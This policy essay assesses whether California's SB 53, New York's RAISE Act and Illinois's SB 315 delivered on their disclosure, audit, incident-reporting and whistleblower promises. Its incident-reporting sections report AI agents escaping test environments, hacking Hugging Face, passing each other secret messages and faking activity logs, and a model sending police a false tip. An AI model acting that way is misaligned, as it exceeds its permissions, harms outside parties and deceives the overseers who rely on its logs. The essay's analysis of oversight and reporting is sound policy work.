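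In the October 2026 letter, Hinton and Bengio called for an international regulator and for security breaches involving AI to be made public, as Nichols reported. So they still thought more disclosure was needed, but they did not see it as a substitute for a regulator.

### Lessig

There is too little evidence to say which explanation fits Lessig, who backed SB 1047 and SB 813 but is not among the named supporters of SB 53 or RAISE. Interviews and news reports on the professors' demands in 2025 and 2026 focus on the other three, who are computer scientists. Lessig may have kept asking for liability, lost interest in it or turned to other subjects.

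### Illinois brings back audits

Illinois offered the researchers a chance to strengthen the disclosure laws, if they had been waiting for one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that after New York aligned its law with California's, the AI safety community had seemed ready to take a year off from big political battles. Instead, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which restored outside audits. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald.

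SB 315 largely follows California's law. It applies to the same large developers and uses the same definition of a catastrophe, but it has New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and New York's maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor until a year later.

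From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. As Levi and colleagues explain, the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor's report must describe each way the developer fell short and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state, and must keep the report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

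These audits have the same basic limit as SB 53's safety plans, because the auditor checks a company's precautions only against the company's own promises. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) therefore calls the requirement "relatively modest." It also warns that some companies' plans are too vague to audit, such as those that say the company "may" ask outside experts for advice.

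In terms of Bengio's complaint about homework, someone else now checks that the company has done it, but the company still sets the assignment.

Trade groups including NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed the audits as premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed auditing standards. The NYU centre thought this argument was weak, since companies and auditors had about 18 months to prepare and the law itself would create demand for auditors. The centre seems right if the auditors' task is to check whether a company kept its promises, which is fairly close to what auditors do in other industries. The objection would have been stronger if auditors had to decide whether a model was safe.

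It isn't clear whether any of the four professors supported the bill. The press release from Illinois Senate Democrats quotes Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, and Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic, who said his company had been the first AI lab to support the bill. It quotes no academic researchers, but any of the four may have backed the bill without being quoted.

Hinton came closest to the subject about three weeks after the governor signed SB 315, when he spoke in Chicago at the annual gathering of America's state legislators (Hendrix, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers Not to Buy Big Tech's Anti-Regulation Pitch*). The speech is good evidence that he still wanted states to regulate AI, but it doesn't show that he had campaigned for audits.

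Illinois is therefore much better evidence about lawmakers and advocacy groups than about the researchers. It also shows that a narrow law didn't prevent a stronger one elsewhere, which matters for Anna's calculation. Illinois legislators could copy most of California's text and spend their effort on the audits. But they added no duty of reasonable care, so they revived only one of SB 1047's requirements.

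### Letters on preemption and the pace of development

Anyone who hoped to build on the state laws also had to keep Congress from overriding them. In 2026 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Mollenkamp reported that it would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it also contained federal safety rules, which made it harder to dismiss. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make the bill harmful overall.

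The letters against preemption came largely from other groups:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published a letter in which state lawmakers objected that the draft would "freeze a sweeping set of state laws".
- In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition of organisations welcomed the draft's transparency rules but urged Congress to pass them without preemption.
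- A letter on whistleblowers from December 2025, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), had individual as well as organisational signatories.

None of these was a letter from AI researchers as a group, and the arguments in them can't be credited to the four professors. At least one well-known academic, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, did argue publicly against preemption. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, he dismissed the complaint that companies can't cope with different rules in different states, pointing out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already do. Schneier was not one of the four professors, so his essay doesn't show what they thought about preemption.

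By September 2026, the legislators behind the state laws were themselves asking for much more. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, the Illinois House sponsor of SB 315, called on leading AI companies to agree on a pace for developing more powerful models until safety research catches up. Outside bodies would verify that the companies kept to it. Gounardes and the Illinois senator Mary Edly-Allen also signed. They were responding to reports that OpenAI's agents had got around safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

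The proposal resembles the agreement Russell had described in July, but the release names only lawmakers as signatories, so it is evidence only of their views. They wanted the pact in addition to state, federal and international action. The legislators who had written the disclosure laws evidently did not think those laws were enough for what AI companies were now building.

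## Whether the disclosure laws have done what supporters said

Hinton and Bengio called SB 53 a step, a claim that is hard to test. The politicians and campaigners behind the bill were more specific about what it would achieve. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, so there is now most of a year's evidence on whether they were right.

### Promises and admitted limits

Supporters made five main promises, though few of them made all five:

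- The public and lawmakers would learn more. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the largest companies would have to publish their safety protocols.
- Companies would have to keep their word. This was the "verify" in "trust, but verify", the working group's phrase that Wiener's staff adopted in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.
- The state would get early warning of danger through incident reports. Jessica Newman, the Berkeley researcher, also hoped that published information would help reveal threats in time.
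- Employees at the leading companies could safely raise concerns.
- All large developers would face the same rules. A legislative finding in SB 53, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, reproduces, complains that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

Supporters were fairly open about what SB 53 lacked. Wiener advertised that it created no new liability. The California State Assembly's privacy committee described it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The law requires no outside audit and sets no standard for how safe a plan must make a model.

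Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions", and that SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles because it required audits and barred the release of some models. The analysis appeared ten days after SB 53 took effect, so it assesses the law's design rather than companies' behavior under it.

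### OpenAI's reading of its own plan

Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety plan and the state holds the company to it. A dispute over one OpenAI model showed how hard it can be to enforce such a plan.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety plan requires special safeguards for models that pose a high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that risk level, but the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it.

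OpenAI replied that the group had misread the plan. According to Fortune, the company said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the plan's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model.

This is partly a success for disclosure. Outsiders compared what OpenAI had promised with what it did, and they could call the difference illegal rather than just disappointing. But OpenAI wrote the promise, decided what it meant, and published its interpretation on the day it released the product. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for safety plans, so a vague plan protects a company better than a precise one unless the attorney general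 wins a case in court.

California hasn't settled how precise the plans should be. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still listed this in *Trust but Verify* among the state's open choices, along with which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort through incident information. They are sympathetic judges, since their lead writer, Scott Singer, also co-wrote the working group's report, and their co-author Cuéllar co-led that group. Even so, they wrote that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in American AI regulation.

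Lawmakers are struggling to tell whether the law works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. She was not accusing any particular company. Anyone can read the published plans, but only people with inside access can find out whether a company follows its plan. Companies send their summaries of risks from internal use only to the state.

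State officials may not know what to do with that material either. In February, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) pointed out in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that neither state's law provides a framework for analysing incident reports or reports on internal use. They thought enforcement would decide whether the laws created real accountability or were "merely symbolic". If the chair of the committee that examined the bill can't tell who is complying after seven months, the laws have so far done poorly at giving lawmakers the better information that supporters promised.

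### Incidents that nobody had to report

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments or took other unauthorised actions, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems. Supporters of SB 53 had wanted early warning of such incidents.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local found that the law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either, or a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. Journalists later tied the May incident to OpenAI.

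The main reason is that SB 53 counts loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

Snow's conclusion is open to question on one point, though, because SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably did not apply, because the agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. If so, whether the law covered this case would have depended on how much the deception had raised the risk of a catastrophe.

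In his quoted answer, Snow doesn't explain which part of the definition the hack didn't meet. A spokesperson for his office said only that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but few such incidents involve a company losing control of hundreds of its own agents.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy think tank GovAI, says the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI developers and the companies their agents had breached. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

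The US government then adopted a broader definition of an incident than California's. In October the White House's new AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published guidance on how to prepare for and respond to them. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance covers near misses and any significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. But the guidance is voluntary, whereas California's narrower definition is binding on companies in that state.

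| Rules | Does the Hugging Face hack count? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably, if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| RAISE as passed in June 2025 | Probably, on the same condition | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| SB 53 | No, according to state officials | None |
| RAISE as amended | Probably not, if New York reads California's definition the same way | None |
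| EU rules | OpenAI notified the authorities | No independent investigation required |
| Federal guidance, October 2026 | Yes | Voluntary reporting |

Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, and California's first public summary of them is not due until 2027, so companies may have told the state about events that nobody else knows of. But the public knows of several serious incidents, and the law did not require a report on the most prominent one.

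#### Slow detection and limited investigations

A wider definition would not have been enough, because California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour reporting deadlines both start only when a company discovers an incident. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October, according to Hoefer. Neither deadline would have shortened the two months before Anthropic detected the tip.

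OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, proposed a partial fix in August 2026. It asked California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. It also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, suggested that large companies could absorb the cost of such rules more easily than their competitors.

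OpenAI may well have had that in mind, since it said its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the new rules would mainly burden OpenAI's largest rivals, not start-ups, if California kept SB 53's revenue threshold for them. Monitoring is also a good idea regardless of OpenAI's motives.

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the California, New York and Illinois laws require developers to report some incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the company must keep.

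The research groups METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face hack only because OpenAI let them in. OpenAI limited them to events from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that they had done a good job but had barely discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

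GovAI recommended that governments require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses, specify which data developers must preserve, and cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also suggested piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for candid, early reports.

That last suggestion reopens the argument over liability. Hoefer notes that a frank report on what failed and when engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects lawsuits will therefore want its lawyers to draft the report. This is a better reason for caution about liability than most that SB 53's supporters gave in 2025. But it doesn't justify broad immunity, because a state could bar the report as evidence in court and still let victims sue on other evidence.

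#### SB 1047 in hindsight

Several of SB 1047's backers now say Newsom should have signed it. Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face hack. He was running for Congress and had reason to say so, but he was probably right about the bill's reporting requirements, since they covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Bores also called the veto a mistake. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. This matches the gap for audits, which SB 1047 would have first required in 2026 and Illinois will first require in 2028.

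It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. Calvin said the bill would have required companies to take extra measures against this kind of loss of control. But its duty of care covered only critical harms, and the hack did no serious damage, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026). A yearly audit could easily have missed the problem too. OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May, so it may have needed someone willing to stop the test more than it needed the kill switch that SB 1047 required.

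Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Two members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. Mission Local quotes politicians, an advocate and a former employee but none of the four professors, so the article doesn't show whether the professors also regret the veto.

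The incidents also complicate the usual argument for disclosure laws, because rules about what companies must disclose can themselves go out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. California's legislators settled on a definition of an incident in September 2025, but by the following summer it did not cover the incidents people most wanted to know about.

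### Enforcement by other means

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has scrutinised AI companies, though mostly under laws other than SB 53. In February 2026 he was building an AI accountability programme and investigating sexualised images generated by xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). SB 53 does not cover those images because it deals only with catastrophic risk.

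By September Bonta was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Cheng reported that he told an audience his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic and that this was "all hands on deck". The trade newsletter Shopifreaks, in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarised a POLITICO story in which Bonta said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. That list did not include SB 53, which he may still use but doesn't need in order to investigate.

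When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments from the company, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The agreement covers only OpenAI, but it may give him more power over the company than SB 53 does, because OpenAI did not write its terms alone.

Alabama has no law like SB 53, but on 24 August its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena demanding that OpenAI respond to his investigation of the same hack (Alabama Attorney General (2026), in a press release). He had already joined other states in a letter to the company. Since Alabama could start an investigation without a frontier AI law, California's investigation can't be counted as an achievement of SB 53.

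The promise that the state would hold companies to their plans is therefore largely untested. A law can also work by deterrence, because a company may keep its promises to avoid a fine. But it would be easier to believe that companies feared enforcement if the state had ruled on a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, even in OpenAI's favour.

### Whistleblowers

The whistleblower rules are the hardest part of SB 53 for outsiders to judge, because the public rarely hears about a report that was handled well. If an engineer warns the attorney general about a dangerous model and keeps her job, neither she nor her employer has much reason to announce it. The attorney general must publish anonymised summaries of employees' reports, but only from 2027.

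Employees have been willing to speak out, but this doesn't show that SB 53 made them feel safe. Mission Local reported that, by September 2026, more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned in public over safety. Signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much less risky than telling the state that your own team skipped a test. SB 53 was supposed to help employees who report such things to the state, but only if their job is to manage safety risks.

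Other states have tried to fill the gaps. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and give employees monthly updates. SB 53 has much the same requirement, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) cites it as a way the Illinois law goes further than California's. Access to the Illinois attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline is a clearer addition.

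New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute the omission to protections that the state's general law may already provide. In September, New York Attorney General Letitia James's office publicised a portal where tech workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development.

### What companies would have published anyway

Even where companies have done what SB 53 requires, the law may not be the reason. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had promised to publish safety plans before California required it, and the EU's code of practice gave its signatories another reason to write them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, federal and international rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. Such laws are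 easy to pass and comply with, but they don't change much at first.

SB 53 changed developers' safety documents somewhat. The law firm ZwillGen advised developers that they might have to make their existing safety protocols more specific, combine their policies in one framework, and take more care over statements that could now expose them to civil liability. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a framework for SB 53, separate from its existing voluntary policy. Developers must also send California regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which the voluntary plans did not require.

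The law's larger benefit may be one that nobody can observe until a company tries to back out of its safety plan. Suppose a company publishes a serious plan in 2025 because it wants to recruit cautious engineers. By 2028 it is losing money, its rivals are testing less carefully, and its board wants to drop the plan. If the plan were voluntary, the company could delete it from its website, but SB 53 requires the company to keep publishing a plan and to follow it. The company could still weaken the plan, but people would be able to compare the two versions.

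The promise of equal rules was aimed at companies that were already doing less than the leaders. *OmniCompliance-100K* gives the example of the French developer Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral model in late 2023 with benchmark scores but minimal detail about safety testing. The dataset labels this a violation of the principle in SB 53's findings. That label is odd because the law did not exist at the time and findings aren't binding, but the example shows where a disclosure law could add the most. It would be fair to judge the laws by whether companies like this now publish more, which depends partly on whether they meet California's revenue threshold.

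The promise has held up better across state lines. MultiState describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. OpenAI endorsed the result as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it called "reverse federalism". In February, Phillips-Robins and Singer thought the similarity between California's and New York's laws had so far spared developers the substantial extra burden that supporters of federal preemption had predicted. Illinois has since added audits, so the state laws no longer match quite as closely.

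New York copied California's definition of an incident, so its law probably has the same gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed in California's. If the states had kept different definitions, one of them might have required a report of the hack.

California is already adding to its disclosure law. In August 2026, as LaRoche noted, the legislature passed SB 813 and another AI bill, AB 1405. All four professors had backed SB 813 in 2025, and by the time it passed it required independent risk assessments. This lends some support to the view that disclosure laws can lead to stricter ones. But the incidents that prompted much of the debate that summer came to light without SB 53's reporting rules, so the evidence that moved legislators mostly did not come from the law.

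### New York's preparations

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York has only made preparations so far. On 21 September Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for DIGIT, the new state office that will administer the law. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, will be its deputy director (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office then had a little over three months to prepare to receive safety plans, quarterly risk assessments and 72-hour incident reports from some of the world's richest companies.

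The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, the same day Hochul launched a state research institute for AI science and safety. Large developers have until 1 January to register. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the portal requires a login and the state has not said which companies have registered.

Hochul may also be moving towards rules she removed from RAISE or never considered. Spangler reports that she said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which Newsom has also proposed. SB 1047 required one, and Li cited it as a reason to oppose the bill. DIGIT can recommend changes to the RAISE Act and write further disclosure rules on its own, but a mandatory kill switch would probably need new legislation.

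The public will see little of what companies report. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, and DIGIT will publish only anonymised totals and summaries. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and a detailed account of a failed safeguard could help attackers. But the journalists, academics and campaigners whom the California working group counted on to notice harm can't check incidents they don't hear about. Members of the public will be able to report incidents to DIGIT from January, but its first annual summary of reports isn't due until 2028.
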